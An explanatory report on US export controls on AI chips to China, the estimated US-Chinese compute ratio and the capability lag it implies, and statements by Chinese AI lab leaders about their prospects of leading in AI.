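# Export controls, compute scarcity and Chinese expectations about reaching AGI first

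## The US chip controls and what they restrict

Since October 2022 the United States has used export controls to limit the supply of advanced computer chips to China. The controls either forbid the sale of certain chips, chipmaking tools and related services to Chinese buyers or require a government licence for it. The official reason is national security. Developers need computing power, or compute, to train, test and run artificial intelligence, and US officials do not want Chinese companies to use American hardware for AI that could serve weapons programmes, espionage or cyberattacks. Leaders of Chinese AI laboratories call compute their main constraint, and several of them say the United States will probably stay ahead.

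The goal of the race in such remarks is often artificial general intelligence, or AGI, meaning AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. Speakers disagree on the threshold. Some mean a system that could take over most office jobs, and others mean one that could run a research programme unaided. A forecast about who will reach AGI first depends on which of these the forecaster means.

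### Why AI needs so many chips

A language model is a very large collection of numbers called parameters. In training, a computer adjusts these numbers repeatedly until the model predicts text well. The trained model then uses its parameters again to produce each word of an answer. Training and answering both consist almost entirely of multiplication and addition, and Nvidia's AI chips, called graphics processing units (GPUs), do thousands of multiplications at once.

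In January 2025 US regulators used 10^26 training operations as the threshold for the strongest models. Nvidia's H100, a chip from 2022, has a theoretical speed of about 10^15 operations a second and reaches perhaps 40% of that in a real training run. At that rate, 10^26 operations would take one H100 about 8,000 years, or 30,000 of them about three months. The 30,000 chips must also exchange results constantly, so the speed of the links between them matters nearly as much as the speed of each chip.

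Laboratories use compute for final training runs, research and inference. The final training run is the long computation that produces the model a company releases. Research consists of many smaller runs that compare designs, data and training methods. Most of these yield nothing useful, and customers see none of them. Inference means running the model for users. It takes more compute as the number of users grows and as the model produces more text for each, and a model that works for hours on a programming task produces a great deal of text.

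A laboratory with a fixed stock of chips has to divide them among final training runs, experiments and serving customers. It can protect a final run by cancelling experiments, but then it knows less when it plans the next model. It can also turn customers away and lose the revenue. The complaint that a company "lacks compute" is therefore incomplete unless the reader knows which of these uses is short of chips.

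Final training runs, experiments and serving users also need different hardware. A final run needs tens of thousands of fast chips with fast links between them. Experiments can run on smaller, separate groups of chips. Serving depends heavily on how quickly a chip can read its memory, because it must read through the model's parameters for every word it generates. US regulators have measured chips mainly by calculation speed, but a chip that scores low on that measure can still serve users well.

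### From October 2022 to the AI Diffusion rule

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an office of the US Commerce Department, writes and enforces the controls. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets it change them without prior notice or comment, as BIS noted in *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026), and it has often done so.

The first broad controls, in October 2022, covered chips that were fast both at calculation and at exchanging data with other chips, including Nvidia's A100 and H100. They also restricted tools for making advanced chips and US citizens' help to Chinese chip factories. In response, Nvidia made the A800 and H800 for the Chinese market, which had slower links between chips but calculated nearly as fast.

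BIS closed that gap in October 2023. It dropped the link-speed test and relied on total processing performance (TPP), which is a chip's peak speed in trillions of operations a second multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. The H100 does about 990 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is about 15,800. The new limit was 4,800, which the H800 far exceeded, and chips that pack a lot of performance into a small area faced a stricter test.

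The October 2023 package also applied outside China. Since 17 November 2023, exporters have needed a licence to supply such chips to a company headquartered in China, even when the buyer is a subsidiary in a third country, according to Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026). "D:5" is the regulations' label for countries under a US arms embargo, including China; Macau is listed separately. In the same round, BIS added two Chinese developers of AI chips and their subsidiaries, 13 entities in all, to its Entity List, a blacklist of organisations that can receive US technology only with a licence. Foundries, which make chips to other companies' designs, then needed a licence to send finished chips to these developers, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions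 on Advanced Chips*.

The next round, in December 2024, aimed more at China's ability to make its own chips. With *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024), BIS extended US jurisdiction over goods that foreign companies make with American technology. It also added more names to the Entity List and restricted high-bandwidth memory, the stacked memory that feeds data to an AI chip.

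Two more rules followed in the last week of the Biden administration. The larger was BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually known as the AI Diffusion rule. It would have created a worldwide licensing system for advanced chips, with an exception for 18 allies and partners. It would also have controlled, for the first time, the parameters of the strongest closed models, those trained with more than 10^26 operations. Exporters had until 15 May 2025 to comply with most of it, as Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI* explains. Industry and allied governments protested, and exporters never had to comply because the Trump administration announced that month that it would not enforce the rule.

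That retreat left exporters unsure which older requirements still applied, as Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes. BIS (2026) resolved one of these questions only a year later, in guidance of 31 May 2026. The licence requirement for companies headquartered in China remained in force wherever they operated, because it dated from 2023, before the AI Diffusion rule.

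BIS's foundry rule of 16 January 2025, *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025), remains in force. When a foundry or chip-packaging company handles an advanced logic chip for a client, BIS presumes that the chip is a restricted AI chip for data centres. The manufacturer cannot export the chip freely until it overcomes that presumption. Under a follow-up rule of April 2026, it can do so if BIS has approved the chip's designer, if an approved packaging company is involved, or if the designer meets set criteria.

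### The H20 and the H200

Nvidia built the H20 to fit under the limits of October 2023. Its TPP is below 2,400, about 15% of the H100's, but it reads its memory faster than the H100. That made it well suited to serving users but not to a large final training run. In April 2025 the Trump administration told Nvidia that the H20 needed a licence too, and sales stopped. In July the administration promised to grant licences, and in August Nvidia agreed to give the US government 15% of its revenue from H20 sales in China. By then Beijing had begun to discourage Chinese companies from buying the chip.

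In December 2025 President Trump went further and decided to allow sales of the H200, which calculates as fast as the H100 and has larger and faster memory. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) made the change formal on 15 January 2026. Until then, BIS had applied a presumption of denial to license applications for such chips. It now reviews them case by case, provided that the chip is no more powerful than the H200 and is already on sale in the United States.

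Under the export conditions, shipments of a product to China and Macau may not exceed half of the shipments to US customers, according to the law firm Pillsbury. A US laboratory free of Chinese control must test a sample of each batch. The buyer must have physical security and customer checks that prevent unauthorised remote access to the chips. At the same time, the US government raised tariffs on chips of the same class, according to Morgan Lewis' *BIS Revises Export Review Policy for Advanced AI Chips Destined for China* (2026).

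All this produced no sales at first. On 24 February 2026, David Peters, the Commerce Department's assistant secretary for export enforcement, told a House committee that Nvidia had yet to sell a single H200 to China (Bloomberg, *Nvidia Has Sold Zero H200s to China, Top US Export Enforcer Says*, 2026). Under a case-by-case policy, exporters may apply for a licence, but chips arrive only if BIS grants it on terms that Nvidia and the buyer can accept, and if Beijing lets the buyer go ahead.

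### The rule of November 2026

Until late 2026, the controls applied to the chips themselves, so a Chinese company that rented time on chips in a Malaysian data centre was largely outside the system. Wiley Rein (2026), in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*, traced this gap to a January 2009 advisory opinion, reaffirmed by BIS in 2014, that providing computing capacity over a network is not an export. Michael Lawler, a Republican from New York, told colleagues in Congress that cloud access gave China "a real tool to sidestep" the restrictions, and his bill to cover remote access passed the House, according to ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026).

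US authorities are investigating Megaspeed, a Singapore-based company that supplies Chinese firms with compute from Nvidia chips in Southeast Asia, on suspicion of diverting restricted chips to China. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing. Scrutiny of Jensen Huang's ties to its former head led him to resign as Nvidia's chief executive days before the new rule appeared. On 23 November, hours after Nvidia's board brought Huang back, the Commerce Department moved to add Megaspeed and six other entities to the Entity List, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *US blacklists Megaspeed, targeting firm central to Nvidia crisis* (2026).

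BIS filed the rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), on 16 November. It is an interim final rule, so it took effect on publication, on 19 November, with public comment to follow. According to BIS's press release, the Treasury Department and the National Security Council wrote it. The rule uses "super intelligence" where earlier rules used "artificial intelligence" because an executive order changed the term. The change implies nothing about how capable the systems are.

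Under the main provision, anyone who exports, re-exports or transfers advanced AI chips now needs a licence if they know the chips will go to a data centre, anywhere in the world, that supplies "significant" compute to companies headquartered, or with an ultimate parent, in Macau or a D:5 country. Compute is significant if it totals more than 12 million TPP, at one site or across several sites that work as a single system.

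An H100 has a TPP of about 15,800, so the threshold of 12 million TPP equals about 760 H100s. By the earlier calculation, those chips would need roughly ten years for a run of 10^26 operations. A data centre that stays under the threshold could therefore host a Chinese laboratory's experiments and serve some of its customers, but it could not train a frontier model, one of the most capable of its time, soon enough to matter. The rule restricts the final training run most, but it also constrains anyone who serves users on a large scale.

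The control also covers changes of use. Morrison Foerster point out that an operator that installs American chips for European customers and later wants to rent them to a Chinese company needs a licence to do so, even if it had no part in the original export. Commercial recommender systems, the software that chooses what online shops and social media show people, are exempt. BIS will judge licence applications case by case, not refuse them all, so how much Chinese laboratories lose depends on decisions it has yet to make.

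A data centre already supplying significant compute to such companies must obtain a licence within 90 days of the effective date, by 17 February 2027, or "face future export restrictions". The 60-day comment period ends on 19 January 2027. Qualifying shipments already in transit have a 30-day grace period. The rule may also lead to lawsuits, or at least lobbying, over earlier remote-access deployments, because BIS used it to make assertions about their legality that Morrison Foerster considers contestable.

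A separate provision requires a licence for advanced AI chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where BIS sees a higher than normal risk that chips will be diverted to prohibited buyers. Companies with American headquarters or an American ultimate parent are exempt if the exporter reports the transaction. The Secretary of Commerce can add countries to the list. BIS also warned that governments that tolerate evasion could face import restrictions or a lower standing in the US export control system.

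BIS narrowed the ways foundries can overcome the January 2025 presumption. The remaining ways depend on where the chip's designer is located and where its ultimate parent is headquartered. A Chinese company that designs its own AI chip to replace the Nvidia chip it cannot buy will therefore find it harder to have a foundry in a third country make it. BIS also deleted the AI Diffusion rule, including its control on model parameters, eighteen months after it gave up on enforcing the rule. Restrictions on who may use American AI models are separate.

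The US has both tightened and loosened its controls. In September 2025 BIS extended them to affiliates of companies on its blacklists. It suspended that extension in November for a year, and has now prolonged the suspension to 10 January 2027. The rule prolonging it came out in November 2026, on the day President Trump left for Asia, where he expected to meet Xi Jinping for the third time that year. Trump also suggested that Howard Lutnick, his commerce secretary, may have held back restrictions on Megaspeed to avoid a "blow up" with China. A Chinese laboratory planning two years ahead therefore has to guess at American diplomacy as well as chip supply.

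### How Chinese companies still obtained US compute

Chinese companies have kept some access to American chips by three routes. They have bought chips that US rules or licences allowed, such as the H20. They have rented compute abroad through remote access, which the November rule now narrows. And some have received smuggled chips. C4ADS (2026), a research organisation that studies illicit networks, reported in September 2026 that restricted Nvidia chips continued to reach China despite years of controls. The quantities significantly affect the size of the American advantage, but estimates of them have wide margins of error.

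A laboratory cannot safely base a five-year plan on any of these routes. Licence policy can change within months, as it did for the H20, a rented data centre may lose its permission in February, and smuggled supply is illegal and uncertain. US officials want the controls to preserve an American lead, and several leaders of Chinese laboratories already expect that lead to last.

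## How large the compute gap is and how many months it is worth

*How to Increase America's AI Lead Over China* (Pilz and Khan, December 2026), published with the Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, estimates how much compute the largest AI developers in each country have. It measures compute in B300 equivalents, the number of Nvidia B300 chips that would have the same processing capacity. The B300 dates from 2025 and is a few times as fast as the H100. The top five US developers have an estimated average of 1.37 million B300 equivalents each, and the top five Chinese developers have an average of 130,000, a ratio of about 10. Pilz and Khan see an 80% chance that the true ratio is between 6 and 18.

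### What the ratio counts

The size of the gap depends on how chips are counted. Counting by data centre location gives an American-to-Chinese ratio of about 11. The Chinese total then excludes chips that Chinese companies rent in Malaysia and elsewhere. The American total can even include chips used by Chinese companies, which may legally build data centres in the United States and use them from home, as Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026) of the chip research firm SemiAnalysis point out in *No Red Flags*.

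Counting compute by the user's nationality lowers the ratio to 8.1, because the chips that Chinese users rent move to the Chinese side. If the American total is about the same on both counts, Chinese users have roughly a third more compute than is located in China. The remote-access rule of November 2026 targets this extra compute.

The ratio is smallest, at 6.2, for memory bandwidth (how fast a chip reads its memory), because China's stock includes chips like the H20 that are much stronger on memory than on calculation. So 6.2 is probably the better guide to how many users each side can serve, and 10 is probably the better guide to training.

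Compute is also very unevenly distributed within China. ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, has about 350,000 B300 equivalents for Seed, its AI research team. That is more than half of the 650,000 held by the top five Chinese developers combined. DeepSeek, which became famous in January 2025 for its cheap and capable models, has about 35,000. The average top-five US developer has about four times as much compute as Seed, nearly forty times as much as DeepSeek, and about twice as much as all five Chinese developers combined.

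Other estimates of the national ratio are mostly a little lower. The research group Epoch AI uses customs records to work out where AI chips ended up. Its *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that 72% of the AI compute added since 2022 went to the United States and about 10% to China, including chips that China made itself. That is a ratio of about 7 by location, compared with Pilz and Khan's 11. The writer Dan Wang also puts it at roughly 7 in Freedom Frequency's *America and China*, and Parrack (2026) uses 9 in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* The gap between the two countries' largest data centres is wider. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's site in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, has 7% of the capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the largest in the world.

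Some much larger numbers in the debate count only the chips added in a single year, not all those already installed. In an earlier IFP forecast for 2026, for example, the United States would obtain 31 times as much new AI compute as China that year if it banned all AI chip exports to China and nobody smuggled any. The ratio would fall below four if it allowed sales of the B30A, a cut-down B300 for the Chinese market. Export policy can quickly change how much compute each country adds in a year, but it changes the total much more slowly because chips from earlier years keep running.

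### Restricted chips that reached China

Any estimate of China's total compute has to include a guess about chips that entered the country despite export controls. Nanos and colleagues estimate that the restricted Nvidia chips that ended up in China draw more than 1.5 gigawatts. That is enough to run about a million H100s, which each draw about 1.4 kilowatts including their share of the server and network. Newer chips do more computation per watt, so the total compute is larger if many of the chips are recent.

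Part of their evidence is public trade data. China records imports by the country where the goods were made, while Taiwan records exports by the country it ships them to. If a factory in Taiwan ships a server to Malaysia and a trader then moves it to China, the server appears in China's imports from Taiwan but not in Taiwan's exports to China. China reports importing 75 times as much server value from Taiwan as Taiwan reports exporting to China.

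The same customs category also covers ordinary servers, which anyone may sell to China, so Nanos and colleagues identify AI servers by price. Shipments through Indonesia and Malaysia average $350,000 to $450,000 a unit, and they argue that only AI servers cost that much. They find at least about $11 billion of such trade in 2026, excluding chips that Malaysian companies keep and rent to Chinese customers. They believe that re-exports from the United States are the largest source. Readers can check the trade figures but not the total of 1.5 gigawatts, which rests partly on private sources and on data that SemiAnalysis sells.

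Epoch AI estimates that between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100 equivalents had been smuggled into China by the end of 2025. The median estimate of 660,000 would be about a third of all the compute in China. Epoch AI also found that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China.

This uncertainty is large enough to change the headline ratio. A ratio of 10 that counts smuggled chips at Epoch AI's median estimate would rise to about 12 if smugglers brought in only 290,000 H100 equivalents, and fall to about 7 if they brought in 1.6 million. Much of Pilz and Khan's interval could come from this uncertainty.

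### Two scenarios to 2030

Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* (Reva Goujon and Ben Reynolds, 2 December 2026) projects the compute gap under two American policies. Rhodium, a research firm that follows the Chinese economy, compares the compute installed in the United States with all the compute available to Chinese firms, at home or abroad.

In the first scenario, President Trump takes a transactional approach and lets Chinese firms rent American compute, but only through the large US cloud companies. The ratio peaks at 7 in 2027. By 2030 it falls to 5 if China fails to expand its own chip production, and to 3 if it succeeds.

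In the second scenario, the administration and Congress enforce the controls on remote access and smuggling and withdraw the licences for the H200. The ratio doubles in 2027, from 6 to 12. By 2030 it reaches 17 if Chinese chip production grows slowly, or falls to 5 if production grows as fast as in Rhodium's optimistic case.

American policy therefore matters most if Chinese chipmaking does badly. In that case strict controls raise the 2030 compute ratio from 5 to 17, but if Chinese chipmaking does well, they raise it only from 3 to 5. Chinese factories are far from the optimistic case today. Epoch AI expects Huawei to make less than 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026. Rhodium thinks a muddled path between the two policy scenarios is most likely, because fear of Chinese retaliation and quarrels inside the White House will keep Washington from committing to either.

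Spending plans also suggest that the gap will last. According to Brookings, the four largest American cloud and internet companies planned to spend $650 billion in 2026, mostly on AI infrastructure, while Alibaba plans to invest over $53 billion in AI in three years. That is an average of about $160 billion a year for each American company, about nine times Alibaba's $18 billion. Chinese developers also have less income to spend on closing the gap. Epoch AI estimates that China's six leading AI firms earn about a tenth of the combined AI revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic.

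Several of these authors want tighter controls, including Pilz and Khan, as their title suggests, and IFP, which argued against selling the B30A. Anthropic also campaigns for stricter limits on Chinese access to compute, and it competes with Chinese laboratories for customers. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, argues that tighter controls would speed up Chinese self-reliance, and Nvidia would like to sell more chips. Rhodium tests both policies but holds that either would require Washington to first stop smuggling and unregulated remote access. Parrack uses the ratio to argue that the United States has room to slow down its most advanced AI research. Epoch AI's figure of 7, built from customs records, falls inside Pilz and Khan's interval, which is some reassurance that advocacy has not driven their result.

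### Turning a ratio into months

A ratio of 10 sounds enormous, but compute has been growing so fast that a tenfold difference corresponds to a modest stretch of time. Suppose compute in both countries doubles every d months, and the American total is R times the Chinese one. After t months the Chinese total has grown by a factor of 2^(t/d). It matches today's American total when 2^(t/d) = R, which gives

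t = d × log2(R).

Here log2(R) is the number of doublings it takes to get from 1 to R, which is about 3.3 when R is 10. If each doubling takes seven months, China will have today's American compute in about 23 months, but the United States will by then still have ten times as much as China.

The number of months a compute gap is worth depends on the doubling time as much as the ratio. Epoch AI's Josh You, in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, estimates that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, up from $433 million in all of 2023. Spending that quadruples each year doubles every six months. OpenAI's spending triples each year, so it doubles about every 7.6 months.

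Seven months is between the two, but it is still an assumption. Spending doesn't directly measure capacity, because newer chips deliver more compute per dollar. Two fast-growing companies also don't represent a whole country, whose total stock includes older chips and chips put to other uses, and may well grow more slowly. The table shows how the delay changes across Pilz and Khan's interval.

| Ratio of US to Chinese compute | Delay if compute doubles every 6 months | Every 7 months | Every 12 months |
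|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 16 months | 18 months | 31 months |
| 10 | 20 months | 23 months | 40 months |
| 18 | 25 months | 29 months | 50 months |

Because the formula uses a logarithm, large changes in the ratio make fairly small changes in the delay. Tripling the ratio from 6 to 18 adds only 11 months at a seven-month doubling time. Rhodium's extreme outcomes for 2030, ratios of 3 and 17, correspond to delays of 11 and 29 months. The difference between the ratio by user (8.1) and the ratio by location (11) corresponds to about three months, which is roughly the most the United States would gain if the November rule ended Chinese remote access altogether.

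The formula also assumes that compute grows at the same rate in both countries. If Chinese compute doubled every 12 months and American compute every seven, China would need 40 months to reach today's American level, and the ratio of American to Chinese compute would keep growing.

### How far behind Chinese models are

The usual measure of how far Chinese models trail American ones is the capability lag, the time between an American model first reaching a given score on a set of tests and a new Chinese model matching it. Most published figures compare open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, with closed ones. This is a reasonable proxy for comparing China with the United States because the best open-weight models are Chinese, but it is inexact because ByteDance has kept its main models closed.

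*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures the gap with an index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis that puts models from different years on a common scale. On 3 December 2026 the best open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Beijing company Moonshot AI, with a score of 337. Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that level about three months (93 days) earlier. The best public model, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368.

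The lag depends on the day one measures it. It was 64 days when Moonshot released Kimi's weights on 4 November, and it grows by a day every day until the next Chinese release. Moonshot had already opened the model to paying users on 23 October (Willison, 2026, *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*), and the lag counted from that date was 52 days. On Artificial Analysis's other main index, Kimi scored 55 that day, second to Claude Opus 5.5 at 58 and ahead of Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra at 53.

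Raschka's figures also cast doubt on any simple link between chips and model performance. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, was 177 days behind the frontier, about three months further back than Kimi, which comes from a much smaller company in Beijing. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon and four other American companies together own about 71% of the world's AI compute.

The lag is longer on other measures. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts the average at about three months in October 2025 and four months in May 2026. The four-month lag amounted to 8 points on Epoch AI's capability index, similar to the difference between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. The lag was longer in cybersecurity, where the best open-weight model on Epoch AI's cyber index in October 2026, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, matched the scores closed models had reached six to seven months earlier. On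 a test of following furniture assembly from photographs, the lag was about seven months.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) found a similar but narrowing gap in cybersecurity in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* Two Chinese models matched closed models from four to seven months earlier, compared with a gap of six to ten months through most of 2025. Dan Wang estimates an overall gap of six to nine months. Together, these sources put the capability gap at about two to nine months, with no clear trend, while the compute gap is worth about two years.

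### Why the lags are shorter than the compute gap

Part of the difference is measurement error, because a benchmark lag compares only publicly available models, and American laboratories have stronger unreleased ones. Jared Kaplan's *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) charts results for Anthropic's models, including three unreleased ones from August, September and November 2026. The November model scored well above Fable 5.2, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese news report on the chart. OpenAI had earlier published a similar chart that included an unreleased model. Raschka notes that laboratories may have reached the scores earlier in private. Chinese companies have unreleased models too, so the true gap is longer than the public one only to the extent that American companies hold theirs back for longer, which nobody outside the companies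 can measure.

Benchmarks can also overstate the ability of later models, because developers who know the popular tests can train on similar tasks. On old tests, strong models all score near the maximum, which hides the differences between them. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) argue in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that each benchmark suits a particular era, so it is a mistake to use one set to compare models from several years. The lag is about twice as long in cybersecurity and furniture assembly as on the broad indexes, which fits this explanation, though Chinese laboratories may have put less work into those skills.

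These corrections might add some months, but they are unlikely to turn three to seven months into 23. Most of the remaining difference has to do with how companies use their chips.

A single training run needs only a small part of a country's compute. According to 机器之心, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish wrote on X that the company trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, with fewer than 10^26 operations, and many with considerably fewer. In a LessWrong post, backslashN (2026) reports a clarification that the figure includes the later stages of training. A commenter there points out that the very largest Claude models may have used more, since McCandlish's claim covers only "most" models.

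By the earlier calculation, 10^26 operations would take 30,000 H100s about three months. If a B300 is only twice as fast as an H100, DeepSeek's 35,000 B300 equivalents could finish the run in about six weeks, and ByteDance's Seed could finish it in under a week. Both would have to stop all other computing during the run, and they would need training methods as efficient as Anthropic's. McCandlish believes Anthropic trains more efficiently than its rivals, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). Even so, a Chinese laboratory that knew exactly how to train such a model would have enough chips to do it.

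The limit in the November rule is also less effective against smaller training runs. A data centre just under that limit, with about 760 H100s, would take ten years to perform 10^26 operations but only one year to perform 10^25. McCandlish wants regulators to use 10^25 as their threshold for large developers, because a threshold of 10^26 misses some capable models.

Finding out what works takes more compute than copying it. McCandlish attributes much of the recent growth in capability to better algorithms, though he regards compute as an important foundation for AI research. The search for better algorithms also uses compute, in experiments that mostly fail. A company that follows can skip many of those failures by imitating what worked or by training on the outputs of stronger models, which is a large reason the lag is so short.

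American chips are also spread across many companies and uses. The AI Futures Project, a group that writes forecasts of AI development, used this point in 2025 to explain why it expected a fivefold national advantage to give a lead of only three to six months. By its figures, Google had about 15% of the world's advanced compute, OpenAI 5 to 10%, and DeepSeek barely 1%. On this argument, China could catch up by pooling its chips, because a model's quality depends on the compute in a single project. Pilz and Khan's numbers now make this less plausible, since the five largest Chinese developers together have about half as much compute as one average American rival.

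Research speed also rises less than proportionally with compute. Parrack, who writes for the research organisation Forethought, estimates that a leading American laboratory with 3.5 times the compute of its Chinese counterpart might do research about 1.9 times as fast, which is close to the square root of the compute ratio. If this relationship holds at larger ratios, which is a guess, ten times the compute would make research about three times as fast.

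The compute advantage is closer to its full size when companies put the models to work. If American and Chinese models were equally good, nine times the compute would run about nine times as many copies in offices, laboratories or the armed forces. Parrack adds that the margin could be wider. If China has 1 unit of compute and the United States has 9, and each spends 0.5 on research, the United States has 8.5 left for running models, 17 times China's 0.5. A Chinese company whose model is three months behind an American one may still lack the compute to serve everyone who wants to use it.

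## What Chinese lab leaders say about compute and their chances

Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, was complaining about chips well before his company became famous. He had made his money with High-Flyer, a quantitative hedge fund that paid for DeepSeek's early work. In 2023 High-Flyer was the only Chinese company outside the technology giants with a stock of 10,000 Nvidia A100 chips, according to *Deepseek*, which includes a translation of an interview Liang gave a Chinese outlet in July 2024. It was published by ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology. Liang could not simply order more A100s, because Washington had restricted them in October 2022.

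When the interviewer asked whether DeepSeek would raise outside money, Liang said he had no plans to. "Money has never been the problem for us," he said, adding that the problem was the ban on shipments of advanced chips.

He also thought that Chinese laboratories got less out of each chip than the best foreign ones. He estimated that a Chinese laboratory might need twice the compute for the same result because of its weaker model designs and training methods. It might also need twice as much training data because it used data less efficiently, which would double the compute again. An equal model would therefore take four times the compute.

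A fourfold handicap is two doublings, or 14 months if compute doubles every seven months, and it comes on top of any shortage of hardware. Liang gave no measurements, and he was describing the Chinese industry in mid-2024. But better methods can remove this kind of handicap without an export licence, and DeepSeek had already started by redesigning attention, the part of a language model that relates words to one another. The new design cut attention's memory use to 5–13% of the usual design's.

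At that time, he did not see chips as the only obstacle. He said that Chinese companies had plenty of capital but lacked confidence and did not know how to organise talented people for innovation. He thought the real gap with the United States was between originality and imitation, rather than the one or two years that others spoke of.

### Four answers at AGI-Next

On 10 January 2026, Tsinghua University and Zhipu (known abroad as Z.ai) held the AGI-Next summit in Beijing. ChinaTalk's *The All-Star Chinese AI Conversation of 2026* contains a shortened English transcript. Near the end of a panel discussion, the moderator, Li Guangmi, asked four researchers for "the probability that the world's most advanced AI company will be a Chinese team" in three to five years. He also asked what China would need to go from follower to leader.

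Yao Shunyu, who had worked at OpenAI and had recently joined Tencent as its principal AI researcher, answered first. He thought the probability "quite high", because Chinese teams quickly reproduce whatever someone else discovers and often improve on it, as they did with electric cars. But he said this depends on China making its own lithography machines, which print circuits onto silicon, and getting better software for its chips. Its AI companies also need business customers who will pay. Above all, he said, China needs more people willing to bet on unproven ideas.

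Earlier in the discussion, Li had asked Yao which company was most likely to lead if a new paradigm (a new basic method of building AI) emerged in 2027, and Yao picked OpenAI. His optimism therefore depends on Chinese companies using others' inventions better than the inventors do. That could put a Chinese company ahead for a while, but it would fall behind after each new invention until it learned to copy the new method.

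Lin Junyang, then the technical lead of Alibaba's Qwen models, called it a dangerous question, since a speaker at such an event is "not supposed to pour cold water over everything". He thought American compute might exceed China's by 10 to 100 times. The low end matches Pilz and Khan's estimate. He was at least as concerned about how each side used its chips. He said OpenAI and others put a huge amount of compute into next-generation research, while his own team used most of its compute to serve customers.

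Lin acknowledged that a shortage of chips can help, because it forces a team to design its algorithms and computing systems together, which a rich team has little reason to do. He also regretted not committing to an answer in 2021, when Alibaba's chip designers, who needed three years to bring out a chip, asked him what models would look like in three years. The basic design was still the same in 2026. When Li pressed him for a figure, Lin said 20%, adding that "twenty percent is already very optimistic".

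Within a day, Wallstreetcn's *China's "Four AI Giants" Rarely Share the Stage* (2026) reported that "leaders" put the probability "within 20%". This turned Lin's estimate into an upper limit and attributed it to the whole panel, including Yao, who had said nearly the opposite.

A second translation, Geopolitechs' *A Coversation between China's Big Four in Foundation Models*, includes an exchange that ChinaTalk left out. Li asked Lin whether the widening compute gap frightened him. "You can't afford fear in this field," Lin replied. He said he would be content for his models to solve real problems and create value for society without being the best in the world.

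Tang Jie, Zhipu's founder and chief scientist, gave no probability. His gloomiest remark, in his keynote speech, was that "our gap might still be widening". The many good open models from Chinese companies were weak evidence for some people's belief that Chinese models had overtaken American ones, because the best American models were mostly closed. Geopolitechs' summary has a milder version of his remark, that the gap may not have narrowed, which fits the measured lags because they show no clear trend.

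On the panel, Tang was more hopeful. He acknowledged a gap in research, especially in company labs, but thought Chinese researchers born in the 1990s and 2000s were more willing to take risks than his own generation. He wanted the government to improve the business environment so that people like Lin could spend less time on deliveries and more on new ideas.

Yang Qiang, a computer scientist at the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology, said that although the internet began in the United States, China produced world-leading applications such as WeChat. He expected the same with AI, first in consumer products and then business products. A country could lead in applications without ever having the most advanced model.

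Li did not ask who would reach AGI first, and none of the four offered a view. A forecast of which company will lead in 2029 to 2031 is weak evidence of who the speaker expects to get there first, unless the speaker also says when AGI will arrive. Someone who expects AGI in 2027 and someone who expects it in 2040 could both answer 20%. The panel also left out two important laboratories, Moonshot AI and DeepSeek. Moonshot's head, Yang Zhilin, gave a speech that day, but DeepSeek did not attend.

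Lin's figure is therefore one engineer's estimate about companies. It is also not especially low, because with a compute gap of about ten to one, anyone who believed that compute alone decided the outcome would put the chance well below one in five.

### The minutes of Liang's investor meeting

Liang's fullest statement on compute comes from a PDF that he did not publish. The PDF, which appeared to record a four-hour online meeting between him and DeepSeek's investors, spread through Chinese chat groups in late July 2026. Neither Liang nor DeepSeek had confirmed it when the press reported on it. In *7300字干货版丨梁文锋3小时44分钟闭门会聊了什么？*, 李 and 温 (2026) report that an institution that had invested in DeepSeek vouched for the contents and dated the meeting to May. The technology news desk of Tencent, another investor, published 118 remarks from the meeting, which 华尔街见闻 reprinted in *4小时、118个回答，梁文锋内部交流回应一切*.

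According to the editor's note in 虎嗅网's *来自微信群的“梁文锋谈话实录”（全文）* (2026), speech-recognition software transcribed the meeting, an AI system tidied the result, and names and figures may be wrong. Nobody at the outlet had checked the text against the recording. The substance is probably still genuine.

In *梁文锋四小时投资者交流会实录全文(完整版)*, an unofficial transcript, Liang says that only resources separate Chinese laboratories from American ones. He does not think the cleverest Chinese researchers go abroad, because who leaves is largely a matter of chance. But he says researchers with few chips run fewer experiments and learn less, so a shortage of compute creates a gap in talent. In *DeepSeek Founder Says China’s Biggest AI Gap With US Is Computing Resources*, Zhang reported for the financial news service Yicai his conclusion that differences in talent, models and applications all "can be attributed to differences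 in computing power resources".

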